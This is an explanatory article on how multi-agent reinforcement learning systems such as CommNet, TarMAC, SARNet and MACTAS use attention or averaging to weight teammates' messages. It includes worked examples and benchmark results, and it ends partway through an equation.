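# Attention-based communication among learning agents: how agents weight each other's messages, what it gains and what it costs

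## Why do learning agents need to choose among messages?

Attention-based communication is a family of methods for combining the messages that computer programs send one another while working on a shared task. Each program, or agent, observes part of an environment, acts in it and learns by trial and error to earn more reward. When several agents learn this way in the same environment, the process is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. An agent in a team of ten may receive nine messages before every action, and most of them may have no bearing on what it should do next. With attention, the weighting mechanism inside transformers (the neural networks behind today's language models), the agent learns how much weight to give each message. Researchers began applying attention to teams of agents in the late 2010s, after earlier systems had averaged all the messages.

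### Cars that see one cell ahead

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, tested their agents on a small simulated road junction that illustrates why agents would need messages. Cars arrive at random from four directions on a 14-by-14 grid, with at most ten on the grid at a time. Each car has one of three routes. At every time step, its agent chooses either gas, which moves the car one cell along its route, or brake, which keeps it in place. The agent knows its own car's identity, position and route, but sees only the 3-by-3 patch of cells centred on the car. Two cars heading for the same cell at right angles therefore come into each other's view only one step before they would collide. Both agents must then choose simultaneously, without knowing what the other will do.

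At each step the whole team receives the reward

r = −10 × (number of collisions) − 0.01 × (sum of τ over all cars present),

where τ is the number of steps since a car arrived. The second term stops the agents from settling on the perfectly safe habit of never moving: a car that arrived 20 steps ago costs the team 0.2 per step, and the charge keeps rising. A run lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if it contains even one collision.

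An agent's policy assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed so far. Learning means changing the numbers inside the policy (here, the weights of a neural network) to increase the total reward over a run. The task is cooperative because the cars share one reward, and partially observable because each agent sees only a patch of the grid. Partial observability makes the task much harder to solve. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, estimates the number of policies open to a single agent as roughly the number of actions raised to the power of the number of possible observation histories. Two actions, two possible observations and five steps already give 2 to the power of 32, or about four billion, and the figure multiplies with every further agent. If every agent could see the whole state, the time needed for an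 exact solution would grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Messages can give an agent some of the information missing from its own view. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents have a reason to communicate only when there are several of them and none sees everything.

### Training together, acting apart

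When agents train in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use anything the simulator holds, including the position of every car and the action of every agent. After training, each agent's policy must rely only on what that agent sees and receives. This arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, is still the dominant approach to cooperative tasks, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a review of 29 publications, also describes it as the most common.

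The extra information often enters training through a critic, a second network that uses the full state and every agent's actions to estimate how much reward the team can still expect. Training makes actions with high estimates more probable, and the critic is no longer used once training ends. The critic also eases a problem specific to multi-agent learning. Because all the agents change their policies at once, the environment seems to shift from the perspective of any one agent, and a critic that takes every agent's actions as input can account for that shift.

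Amato notes that the arrangement, in its strict form, requires no communication during execution. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) relaxed it so that each agent acts on its own observation and the messages it receives. Foerster and colleagues had already let their agents communicate during execution through a narrow channel.

The cars must also learn what to put in their messages, because nobody tells them that a certain number means "I am about to enter the junction". Plain trial and error rarely finds such a code. Foerster and colleagues explain that a useful message brings the sender no reward unless the receiver already interprets it correctly, and a sender that gets no reward learns to stop sending it. To let the receiver's errors correct the sender directly, they connected the output of one agent's network to the input of another's during training, so that a message became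 one more layer of numbers in a larger network.

The procedure runs as follows. Agent i's network, with parameters θ, turns its observation into a message m. Agent j's network takes m together with its own observation and produces estimates of how good each action would be. The training algorithm compares those estimates with the rewards that follow and computes an error L. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, then works backwards through agent j's network to find how L would change if each number in m were slightly larger, and carries on into agent i's network by the chain rule:

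∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂m × ∂m/∂θ.

Suppose the derivative of the receiver's error with respect to the first number in the message m is −0.5. Raising that number by 0.1 would then lower the error by about 0.05, so the update adjusts the sender's parameters to raise it. The sender gets a correction for every number in its message, whereas trial and error would give it a single score for the whole message. This method needs messages made of continuous numbers, because a choice between two symbols has no derivative. Foerster and colleagues used noisy continuous messages in training and rounded them to bits for execution. Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept them continuous throughout.

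### CommNet takes the average

The system that Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran on the junction, CommNet, is the baseline against which researchers have measured much of the later work. Each agent's network encodes its observation as a list of numbers called a hidden state (50 numbers in the junction task). That hidden state h serves as the message. Agent j, in a team of N, receives

cⱼ = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ hᵢ, with the sum running over every agent i except j.

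Another part of the network combines cⱼ with agent j's own hidden state to make a new hidden state. The agents can repeat the exchange for another communication round before a final layer computes action probabilities. This method, called mean aggregation, has three advantages: the input has the same size whether three cars are present or ten, the order of the messages does not matter, and dividing by N − 1 keeps the numbers on the same scale as cars come and go.

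With the simplest version of the network, agents at the junction failed in 20.6% of runs without communication and 2.2% with CommNet. For agents with a memory of past observations, CommNet cut the failure rate from 9.4% to 1.6%. The gain grew as the experimenters shrank the field of view, and with CommNet, cars that could see nothing around them still succeeded about 90% of the time. Communication helped much less on a larger map with four connected junctions and up to 20 cars, where the failure rate was 26.9% without it and 22.5% with it. Both rates varied by about six points between training runs. Averaging only over nearby cars gave a failure rate of 21.1%.

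### What an average can lose

Suppose each car sends a single number, +1 for "entering the junction" or −1 for "stopping", and the receiving car averages the messages it gets. It receives one from a car about to cross its path and one from a car on the far side of the map. If the crossing car sends +1 and the distant car sends −1, the average is 0. If they swap messages, the average is still 0, so the receiver gets the same input when it should brake as when it should drive on. If it instead gave the crossing car a weight of 0.9 and the distant car a weight of 0.1, its input would be 0.8 in the first case and −0.8 in the second.

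Averaging can also hide an important message in noise. With ten cars, each car averages nine messages, so a single warning of 1 adds 1/9, or 0.11, to the average. If the other eight messages scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, they add random noise of about 0.09. With 20 cars, the warning adds only 0.05, while the noise falls only to 0.07. The warning's contribution shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of senders, but the noise shrinks more slowly, roughly with the square root of that number, so the same warning is harder to pick out in a bigger team.

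Real messages are vectors, and a long enough vector could in principle reserve different positions for different cars. Senders can also adapt. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues inspected the trained cars, they found that many of the communication vectors were close to zero. Stronger vectors formed distinct clusters, which came from particular places on the road and coincided with another car braking. They suggested the shared channel as a possible reason for the near-silence: "if everyone talks at the same time, no-one can understand". But a sender cannot suit every receiver at once by holding back. By the formula above, the inputs of two agents j and k differ by only (hₖ − hⱼ)/(N − 1). In a team of 20, all the cars therefore receive nearly the same input, although a car one cell from the junction and a car leaving the map need different information.

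According to later work on the same task, *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023), news of neighbouring cars matters more than news of distant ones, and on a large map unrelated information can confuse agents and slow their learning. Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue more generally that excessive or irrelevant messages can make a team perform worse where bandwidth, energy or time is short. The number of messages is a separate worry, since ten agents that all write to one another send 90 messages a step and a hundred send 9,900.

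It is unclear how much of CommNet's trouble with large teams comes from averaging messages. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, tested it on traffic junctions where the cars had no vision. It succeeded in 93.0% of runs on the easy map but only 50.2% on the hard one, where agents with the same shared reward and no communication reached 47.0%. Their own model, IC3Net, reached 72.4% on the hard map. IC3Net also averages messages, and on this task they had switched off its ability to withhold them. It differed from CommNet in that each car learned from its own reward instead of the team's. A good part of CommNet's shortfall was therefore a problem of credit, because an agent with a shared reward cannot easily tell whether its own actions helped.

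In one of the same experiments, the shared average seems to have hurt performance. Ten StarCraft units had to search a map for a single enemy. With CommNet they found it in 9.2% of runs, compared with 18.0% for agents trained on the same shared reward without communication. Singh and colleagues suggest that communication made it easy for the units to gather in one place, and that they then explored together when they should have spread out. In a combat task, where staying together helps, CommNet won 88.0% of runs, compared with 51.8% for the agents without communication.

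### Three things called attention

*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) sorts methods by whether they weight all received messages equally, as an average or a sum does, or unequally. Attention is the main tool for weighting them unequally. "Attention" has at least two other meanings in this literature, and results for one meaning do not apply to another.

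In TarMAC, the system of Das and colleagues, the receiver uses attention to give each incoming message a weight, with the weights summing to one, and then adds up the weighted messages. *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2018) introduced ATOC, in which an "attention unit" decides whether an agent needs to communicate at all. A system can have either mechanism without the other.

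Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put attention inside the critic. Their motivating example is a football defender, who must watch the nearby attackers and the player with the ball but can mostly ignore the opposing goalkeeper. To estimate the value of one agent's action, their critic uses learned weights to sum information from the other agents' observations and actions. The critic is used only during training. Afterwards, each policy acts on its own observation, and the attention mechanism passes no messages between agents. This may be an excellent way to train a team, but only weighting messages and deciding whether to send them count as communication, and a good score for an attentive critic is not evidence about either.

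Weighting messages by attention does not always work better than averaging them. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) found that the benefit in StarCraft battles depended on the scenario.

### The usual tests

A handful of simulated environments supply most of the evidence, and they ask quite different things of an agent.

- Traffic junction asks cars to cross without colliding. The easy version has two one-way roads and at most five cars, the hard version four connected junctions and 20. Some experimenters leave the cars their 3-by-3 view and others remove it, so success rates from different papers are often not comparable.
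- Predator-prey, in the version of Singh and colleagues, sends three to ten predators with little or no vision across a grid to find one prey that never moves. The score is the number of steps they take, and lower is better. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) uses the same name for a harder game, with three prey that move faster than the predators, so that no predator can catch one alone.
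- StarCraft micromanagement gives every unit in a small battle its own agent, against an army under the game's scripted control. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, set up battles with 2 to 27 units on the learning side. The agents must concentrate their fire on one enemy after another without wasting shots on an enemy that is already as good as dead, and each sees only a limited circle around itself, in which a distant teammate looks the same as a dead one. The score is the share of battles won.
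- MAgent Battle sets two armies on a large grid, each trying to eliminate the other. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *MAgent*, designed it for hundreds of agents a side.
- MAgent Pursuit rewards predators for attacking prey, and they do best when they join with nearby teammates to fence the prey in.

Team size is the most important difference among them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that most existing communication methods target small teams and may struggle with dozens or hundreds of agents. They ran their own experiments with 20 to 100 agents, on MAgent and an infrastructure-planning benchmark.

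## How does an agent weight the messages it receives?

CommNet gives every incoming message the same weight, 1/(N − 1). In TarMAC, by Das and colleagues, each receiver computes its own weight for each message at every step. The weight depends on how well two short vectors match, one from the sender and one from the receiver.

### From hidden state to weighted sum

A TarMAC agent carries a hidden state of 128 numbers from one step to the next, which summarises what it has observed, received and done so far. Its network turns the hidden state h into action probabilities and into three vectors for communication. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses TarMAC in its experiments, computes each vector with a single linear layer:

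key: kᵢ = W₁hᵢ + b₁

value: vᵢ = W₂hᵢ + b₂

query: qⱼ = W₃hⱼ + b₃

The matrices W and vectors b hold learned numbers, and in TarMAC all the agents share them. One exchange of messages runs as follows.

1. Every agent i broadcasts its key (16 numbers) and its value (32 numbers). Together they make up the message.
2. Agent j, as a receiver, computes its query. The query has the same length as a key, and agent j does not send it to anyone.
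3. Agent j scores each message. It takes the dot product of its query and the key, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, and divides by the square root of the key length d: sⱼᵢ = (qⱼ · kᵢ) / √d.
4. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights: αⱼᵢ = exp(sⱼᵢ) / Σₙ exp(sⱼₙ), where the sum runs over all senders n. The weights are positive and add up to one.
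5. Agent j adds up the values according to their weights: cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢvᵢ.

The result cⱼ contains 32 numbers, regardless of how many messages arrive. The agent's network receives cⱼ with the next observation, so a message sent at step t can affect the receiver's actions from step t + 1 onward.

### A worked example

Suppose keys have length 4 and a car approaching the junction has the query (1, 1, 1, 1). It receives three messages. Each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

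| Sender | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | exp | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
| B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.090 | −10 | −0.90 |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The car's aggregated input is 6.65 − 0.90, or about 5.75, whereas the plain mean of the three values is 0.

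A second car with the query (1, −1, 1, −1) receives the same three messages. Its dot products are 0, 0 and 4, which give weights of about 0.107, 0.107 and 0.787 and an input of about −6.8. CommNet would give these two cars nearly the same input.

The division by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Litman (2025) explains in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* that if the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With TarMAC's keys of length 16, typical dot products would be around 4 or −4, and the softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one message. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1. Without this division, the dot products 4, 2 and 0 in the example would have given weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

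### Consequences of the formulas

The order of the messages makes no difference, because a sum is the same in any order. Agent j cannot tell which message came from car 3 unless car 3 has put something about its identity into its key or value. The team may also change size. The learned matrices act on one hidden state at a time, so none of them grows with N, and the softmax spreads the weight over however many messages there are. (In a large team each share tends to become thin.)

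The weights depend only on the differences between scores. A message that scores one point above another gets about 2.7 times its weight. Equal scores give equal weights, so the receiver computes the mean of the messages. TarMAC can therefore learn to average wherever averaging works best.

No weight is ever exactly zero, since an exponential is always positive. Litman shows where this comes from. The softmax weights are the unique solution of an optimisation problem: among all sets of weights p that add up to one, they maximise

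Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The first term rewards putting weight on high scores. The second is the entropy of the weights. It is greatest when the weights are equal, and its slope becomes infinite as a weight approaches zero. Replacing the entropy term with a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights gives a function called sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any negative result to zero. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, it would give weights of 1, 0 and 0.

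Das and colleagues consider the small leftover weights a drawback when agents compete, because some of an agent's state always leaks to its rivals. Sparsemax would stop a cooperative receiver from reading a message, but the sender would still transmit it. Avoiding the transmission requires a gate, which decides whether to send the message.

Missing messages need care for the same reason. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* replaces any message that does not arrive with a vector of zeros. A key of zeros has a dot product of 0 with every query, the same score as car C in the example, so by the formula the missing message would get 9% of the weight and pull the sum towards zero. Leaving absent senders out of the softmax is a cleaner solution.

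The sender and receiver both shape the weight. The sender chooses the key and can in effect address its message to a kind of receiver, such as "cars travelling on the west to east road", without naming a particular car. Das and colleagues illustrate this with four agents that each search a grid of coloured shapes for an assigned colour, seeing only a 5-by-5 patch. When agent 2 passes a blue shape, agent 4, whose target is blue, begins to give weight to agent 2's messages and later reaches the blue shape. Their explanation is that agent 2's key encodes the colour it sees, agent 4's query encodes its goal, and the value carries the location. They inferred this from the pattern of weights and did not decode the vectors.

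### Attending to oneself

The sum in TarMAC includes the receiver's own message. Das and colleagues found that this improved performance, especially once an agent had reached its goal and only had to stay there while others still needed its messages.

A likely reason is that the weights must add up to one, so a receiver with three irrelevant messages still has to distribute all its weight among them. If it also scores its own message, it can put some of the weight there instead. Suppose the first car in the example does this, with a dot product of 6 and a value of 0. The scaled score is 3, and the car's own message takes 64% of the weight. The other three share the remaining 36%, and the aggregated input falls from 5.75 to about 2.05. The agent can therefore scale the weights of all the other messages down or up together by raising or lowering the score of its own.

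### Several heads

A single set of weights blends all the messages into one, so opposing values can cancel out. If a car needs two other cars' messages equally, and their values are 10 and −10, it gives each a weight of 0.5 and receives 0. Multi-head attention, the form used in transformers, avoids this by running several copies of the procedure in parallel. Each copy, or head, has its own matrices for queries, keys and values. One head can put its weight on the first car and another on the second, so the receiver gets both 10 and −10 in separate positions of a longer vector. A further linear layer then combines them.

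TarMAC's formulas describe a single head, although later work sometimes calls it multi-headed. A value of 32 numbers can also keep information from two cars separate if the senders learn to put it in different positions. With multiple heads, the receiver separates the information, so the senders don't need to agree on positions.

### Several rounds before an action

After one exchange an agent may know enough to look for something more specific. TarMAC can therefore run several communication rounds before the agents act. Between rounds, each agent updates its hidden state with what it has just received:

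h′ⱼ = tanh(W[cⱼ ‖ hⱼ]).

Here [cⱼ ‖ hⱼ] is the aggregated message and the old hidden state joined end to end, W is another learned matrix, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The agent computes a new key, value and query from h′ⱼ and repeats the five steps, so its second query can depend on what it learned in the first round. For example, a car might learn in the first round that the junction ahead is busy, then in the second give most of the weight to the message from the car that will enter the junction next.

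When every agent hears every other, a second round of messages can help only through better queries and better-informed messages, because it adds no new senders. When range is limited, further rounds also pass information between agents that cannot reach each other directly. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026) uses the same query, key and value formulas for a team of drones, but each drone attends only to itself and to neighbours whose radio link is strong enough. If drone A can reach B, and B can reach C, but A cannot reach C, then C receives A's information in the second round, as part of B's updated state.

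Agents send a full set of messages in each round, so two rounds double the total. Das and colleagues had the experimenter set the number of rounds, so their agents do not learn when one round is enough. According to *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026), the trade-off between one round and several remains underexplored.

### Learning the weights from reward

A TarMAC agent learns to weight messages from the team's reward alone, without labels showing which messages it should have attended to. The reward reaches the policies through a critic. The softmax and the weighted sum are both differentiable, so backpropagation adjusts the keys and queries as well as the values.

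Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derived how much of the correction each part gets. They studied a single attention head trained with cross-entropy, the usual error measure for language models. The error measure enters their attention formulas only through its derivative with respect to the aggregated input, so the same formulas hold for agents learning from reward. Let L be the error and gⱼ = ∂L/∂cⱼ the change in error if the numbers in agent j's aggregated input were slightly larger. Then

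∂L/∂vᵢ = Σⱼ αⱼᵢgⱼ

∂L/∂sⱼᵢ = αⱼᵢ(eⱼᵢ − ēⱼ), with eⱼᵢ = gⱼ · vᵢ,

where ēⱼ is the average of the eⱼᵢ, weighted by attention. A negative eⱼᵢ means that more weight on message i would reduce the error.

Before the first car attended to its own message, its weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If g is −0.1, a larger input would have led to a better action. The three values of e are −1, 0 and 1, and their weighted average is −0.575. The derivatives for the scores are −0.283 for A, 0.141 for B and 0.142 for C. Training moves each score against its derivative, so A's score rises and the other two fall. Litman points out that this has the same form as a standard rule in reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely according to how far its result exceeds the current average. Here the action is putting weight on a message.

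The first formula gives each sender's correction, which is g multiplied by the message's weight, so A's value receives −0.067 and C's only −0.009. A sender whose message has little weight therefore receives little gradient, and that gradient is a poor guide if the weight was a mistake.

Suppose training has gone further, B has left, and the car now gives A a weight of 0.999 and C 0.001. Then the situation changes and C's message becomes the useful one (g is now 0.1). The derivative for C's score is about −0.002. The sign is right, but the correction is some 70 times smaller than C's in the earlier case. A receiver that has learned to ignore a sender will be slow to learn that the sender's messages have become useful. This is also a practical reason for dividing by √d, since lopsided weights early in training would slow all later learning about which senders to attend to.

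Two features of TarMAC reduce the problem. The gradient for a value is summed over all receivers, so a sender that one agent ignores can still learn from another that gives its message weight. And because the agents share parameters, corrections to heavily weighted messages also change how the ignored agents write theirs.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in these formulas. When a value helps a receiver, it gains weight, so it gets more of that receiver's correction, becomes more helpful to it, and gains weight again. This lets senders and receivers specialise without a designer assigning roles. The loop could presumably also amplify accidental early differences, because a message that happens to start with a high weight has more chance to improve.

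A derivative measures the effect of small changes, so it doesn't cover the yes-or-no choice of whether to send a message. *SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit for these choices by removing messages one at a time. During training, a critic estimates how well the receiver will do with all its messages and then with one left out, and the difference is the estimated value of that message. If the first car in the example lost C's message, and A and B took over C's weight in proportion to their own, the aggregated input would rise from 5.75 to 7.31. Comparing the critic's estimates for the two cases would then indicate whether the car was better off without the message.

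### SARNet adds a memory

A TarMAC agent retains information from past messages only in its general hidden state. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication through Structured Attentive Reasoning* (Rangwala and Williams, 2020) introduced SARNet, which gives each agent a separate memory for communication. SARNet computes attention weights from queries and keys much as TarMAC does, but it processes each value before adding it to the others.

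Let mᵢ be agent i's memory from the previous step. When a value vⱼ arrives, the agent multiplies mᵢ and vⱼ element by element. For example, a memory of (1, 0) and a value of (3, 5) give (3, 0), which keeps the part of the message that relates to something in memory. A learned layer takes in both this product and the original value, so information unrelated to the memory can still affect the output. The agent takes the attention-weighted sum of these outputs over all senders, and a final linear layer turns the sum into the new memory. The agent's action depends on that memory and its current observation.

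SARNet's agents exchange messages and then act on them in the same step, whereas TarMAC's messages arrive one step later. Rangwala and Williams argue that cars negotiating a turn need to know each other's current intentions. The drawback is that every agent must wait for the messages before it can act.

SARNet also changes the scoring, though its memory is the more substantial change. A dot product gives equal importance to each position in the query and key, whereas SARNet multiplies the two vectors number by number and gives each position a learned weight before adding up. If the query comes from a linear layer, as in the TarMAC implementation above, that layer could have the same effect by scaling its own outputs. The two scoring rules can then produce exactly the same attention weights, so any advantage would have to come from easier training.

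### Attention over discrete messages

TarMAC's values are continuous numbers, which are hard for people to read. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) has agents choose messages from a fixed vocabulary instead. In one version, a message of length 5 is four zeros and a single 1, which allows five different messages. In the other, it is any string of five bits, which allows 32. Each receiver still computes softmax weights, including one for itself, and uses them to add up the messages.

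The sum is no longer a word. With three single-1 messages and the weights from the worked example, the receiver might get (0.665, 0.245, 0.090, 0, 0), whose entries show how much attention each word received. With bit strings, different pairs of messages can give the same sum. At equal weights, 10 and 01 give (0.5, 0.5), and so do 11 and 00. Unequal weights can separate such cases, which may be part of why fixing all the weights at 1/N hurt discrete messages much more than continuous ones in a test with four predators. Li and colleagues suggest that continuous messages can compensate for missing weights through their content.

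An agent chooses a word by picking the largest of several numbers, a step that blocks the gradient. Li and colleagues therefore feed those numbers directly into the agent's own action network. The part of the network that composes messages can then learn from the sender's own actions, but not from the receiver's error, which in TarMAC corrects every number in a message.

### MACTAS shares a team's value

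TarMAC trains its policies with a critic. In another family of methods, each agent estimates how much every possible action would contribute to the team's future reward and takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, VDN adds the agents' estimates and compares the total with the reward the team receives. If two agents contribute 3 and 2 and the better-informed target is 6, VDN uses the error of 1 to correct both estimates. QMIX, a more flexible relative, combines the estimates with a small network whose weights are never negative, so an action that one agent rates higher never lowers the team's total.

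*MACTAS* (Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues, 2025) adds attention to this arrangement. In VDN or QMIX, an agent's network has a recurrent part, which produces a hidden state hᵢ of 64 numbers, and an output part, which turns the hidden state into estimates for the actions. MACTAS places a stack of transformer layers between the two. These layers take in all the agents' hidden states and return an adjustment zᵢ for each agent, and the output part receives hᵢ + zᵢ instead of hᵢ. The error in the team's total trains the communication along with everything else. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) also builds its attention mechanism on VDN and QMIX.

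The last layer of the stack starts with all its weights at zero, so every zᵢ is zero at first. The agents therefore begin training as if they could not communicate, with no random messages to disturb them. The direct path for hᵢ also matters later. When Wojtala and colleagues removed it, the win rate on one of the hardest StarCraft maps fell from 88.8% to 59.4%, though results without it varied widely between training runs.

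Each transformer layer lets every agent attend to every other, so a stack of three layers works like three communication rounds. The number of parameters in the stack does not depend on team size. However, MACTAS gives each agent its own learned vector to tell the agents apart, and an agent added after training would not have one.

MACTAS usually runs on a central unit that collects the agents' hidden states and sends back the adjustments, so the agents depend on that unit whenever they act. The agents can also compute the adjustments themselves, but this requires a full exchange of messages for every layer. In that case, an agent out of range gets a weight of exactly zero because the others leave it out of the softmax.

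In all these designs, a sender transmits before receiving any request. In *HiComm* (2026), the receiver asks first. It forms a query from what it has seen and what it is missing, compares the query with learned keys for different groups of objects, and picks a group. It then picks one teammate to ask about that group and sends that teammate the query. The teammate returns only the features of the object in its own view that best matches the query.

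## Does weighting messages coordinate a team better than averaging them?

In principle, attention can always match averaging, since equal scores reduce it to the mean. But agents must learn their scores from the team's reward, and they may learn bad ones or learn too slowly. The most direct test is to train the same team twice, once with attention and once with equal weights. Das and colleagues did this with TarMAC in two environments, SHAPES and House3D, and compared TarMAC with CommNet at the traffic junction. The table gives the mean success rate over five training runs, plus or minus one standard error, which estimates how much such a mean typically varies by chance.

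| Task | No communication | Averaging | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 30 × 30 grid, all seek red | 95.3 ± 2.8% | 99.7 ± 0.8% | 99.8 ± 0.9% |
| SHAPES, 50 × 50 grid, all seek red | 83.6 ± 3.3% | 89.5 ± 1.4% | 89.5 ± 1.7% |
| SHAPES, 50 × 50 grid, goals differ | 69.1 ± 4.6% | 82.4 ± 2.1% | 85.8 ± 2.5% |
| House3D, all seek the fireplace | 62.1 ± 5.3% | 64.3 ± 2.3% | 68.9 ± 1.1% |
| Traffic junction, easy, one round | 84.9 ± 4.3% | 99.7 ± 0.1% | 99.9 ± 0.1% |
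| Traffic junction, hard, one round | 74.1 ± 3.9% | 78.9 ± 3.4% | 84.6 ± 3.2% |

### Shared and separate goals

In SHAPES, four agents search a grid of coloured shapes for their targets. On the larger grid, when all four looked for red, attention and averaging both succeeded 89.5% of the time. When two agents looked for red, one for green and one for blue, attention succeeded 85.8% of the time and averaging 82.4%.

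This pattern makes sense. If every agent is looking for red, the location of a red shape is useful to all of them, and one summary of the messages can serve the whole team. If their goals differ, an average mixes information about red, green and blue shapes, and each agent has to pick out the part it needs. But the 3.4-point difference is about as large as its standard error (√(2.1² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.3), and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about three times in ten. The benefit of communicating at all is much clearer, since averaging beat not communicating by 13.3 points on the same task.

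In House3D, four agents search a simulated house for a fireplace, each seeing only what is in front of it. They succeed if all four end up within half a metre of the fireplace in 500 steps. Attention gave a success rate 4.6 points higher than averaging (standard error about 2.5), although the SHAPES results would suggest no benefit when agents share a goal. Attention may have helped because the agents start in different places and face different ways, so a teammate's message is more useful to some of them than to others. It also shortened the average search from 101.3 steps to 82.5. Communicating at all made a bigger difference to search time, since agents that couldn't communicate needed 186.5 steps. Replacing averaging with attention also improved results in IC3Net, which adds a gate.

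### A second round at the junction

With one round of communication, TarMAC succeeded 84.6% of the time on the hard traffic junction, 5.7 points more than CommNet, with a standard error of about 4.7 points on the difference. A second round before each action raised TarMAC's success rate to 97.1 ± 1.6%. That gain of 12.5 points is about three and a half times its standard error and more than twice the one-round gain over CommNet. Further rounds brought no improvement.

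The experiment doesn't show that attention accounts for the whole rise from 78.9% to 97.1%, because Das and colleagues report no averaging team with two rounds, although CommNet can run several. An averaging team would benefit from a second round too. Attentive agents may benefit more, because they also form new queries, but we can't tell how much more without that comparison. CommNet is also a separate system, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained with a different algorithm, so even the 5.7 points may not all come from the weighting.

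The experimenters also varied the length of the value, the part of the message that holds its content. A single number worked almost as well as 64, so the amount of content in each message evidently wasn't what limited the team's performance. Adding a round of communication helped far more than lengthening the message. The experimenters suggest that one real number can carry every meaning the cars needed, since different ranges can stand for different things.

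### A counting game that favours averaging

In *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023) found that averaging messages matched or beat attention in every setting they tried. They had expected attention to do better as messages became harder to summarise.

The task is a one-step game. The environment picks two labels from a pool of L and gives each of N agents one of the two at random. Each agent sees only its own label, sends a message of 16 numbers, and must then say how many other agents have the same label. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. For instance, if three of eight agents hold label A, each of those three should answer 2.

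The table shows the average reward per agent during the last tenth of training, with standard deviations, for five runs in each setting.

| Agents | Labels | No communication | Averaging | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.379 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.380 | 0.998 ± 0.004 | 0.995 ± 0.006 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.379 | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 0.941 ± 0.051 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.379 | 0.993 ± 0.008 | 0.847 ± 0.153 |
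| 8 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.930 ± 0.137 | 0.858 ± 0.178 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.073 | 0.564 ± 0.092 | 0.492 ± 0.104 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.381 ± 0.091 | 0.363 ± 0.046 |

The evidence against attention is stronger for many labels than for many agents. If the standard deviations describe the spread between runs, the gap between the two methods is about twice its standard error with 24 labels, only slightly more than one standard error with 16 agents, and less than half a standard error with 24 agents. Both methods perform much worse in big teams. The number of possible answers grows with the team, and with 24 agents one extra match shifts the average by only 1/23.

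The result for 24 labels is surprising because a message of 16 numbers is too short to give each label its own position, so averaging should blur different sets of labels together. To find out how the agents avoided this, Vanneste and colleagues inspected the messages in a smaller game with three agents, eight labels and messages of four numbers. The agents used only two of the four numbers. With the labels in a suitable order, one grew roughly exponentially from one label to the next and the other roughly logarithmically.

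Such a curve helps the receiver tell pairs of labels apart. If the codes for four labels were 1, 2, 3 and 4, an average of 2.5 could come from 1 and 4 or from 2 and 3. With the codes 1, 2, 4 and 8, every pair has a different average, so the receiver can work out both labels. The learned code was nearly as good. Only two pairs of labels had nearly the same average: 0 and 0, at (2.03, 1.91), and 6 and 7, at (2.05, 1.86). A receiver with label 6 should answer 0 to the first pair and 1 to the second, but would find them hard to tell apart.

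Why did attention do worse? One likely reason is that weights that add up to one can hide how many messages match. Take eight agents, and suppose one position in each value is 1 if the sender's label matches the receiver's and 0 if it doesn't. If k of the seven incoming messages match, averaging gives k/7, and the receiver only has to multiply by 7. Now suppose the receiver has learned to concentrate on matching messages and scores them 5 points above the rest. Its input becomes

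k × e⁵ / (k × e⁵ + 7 − k),

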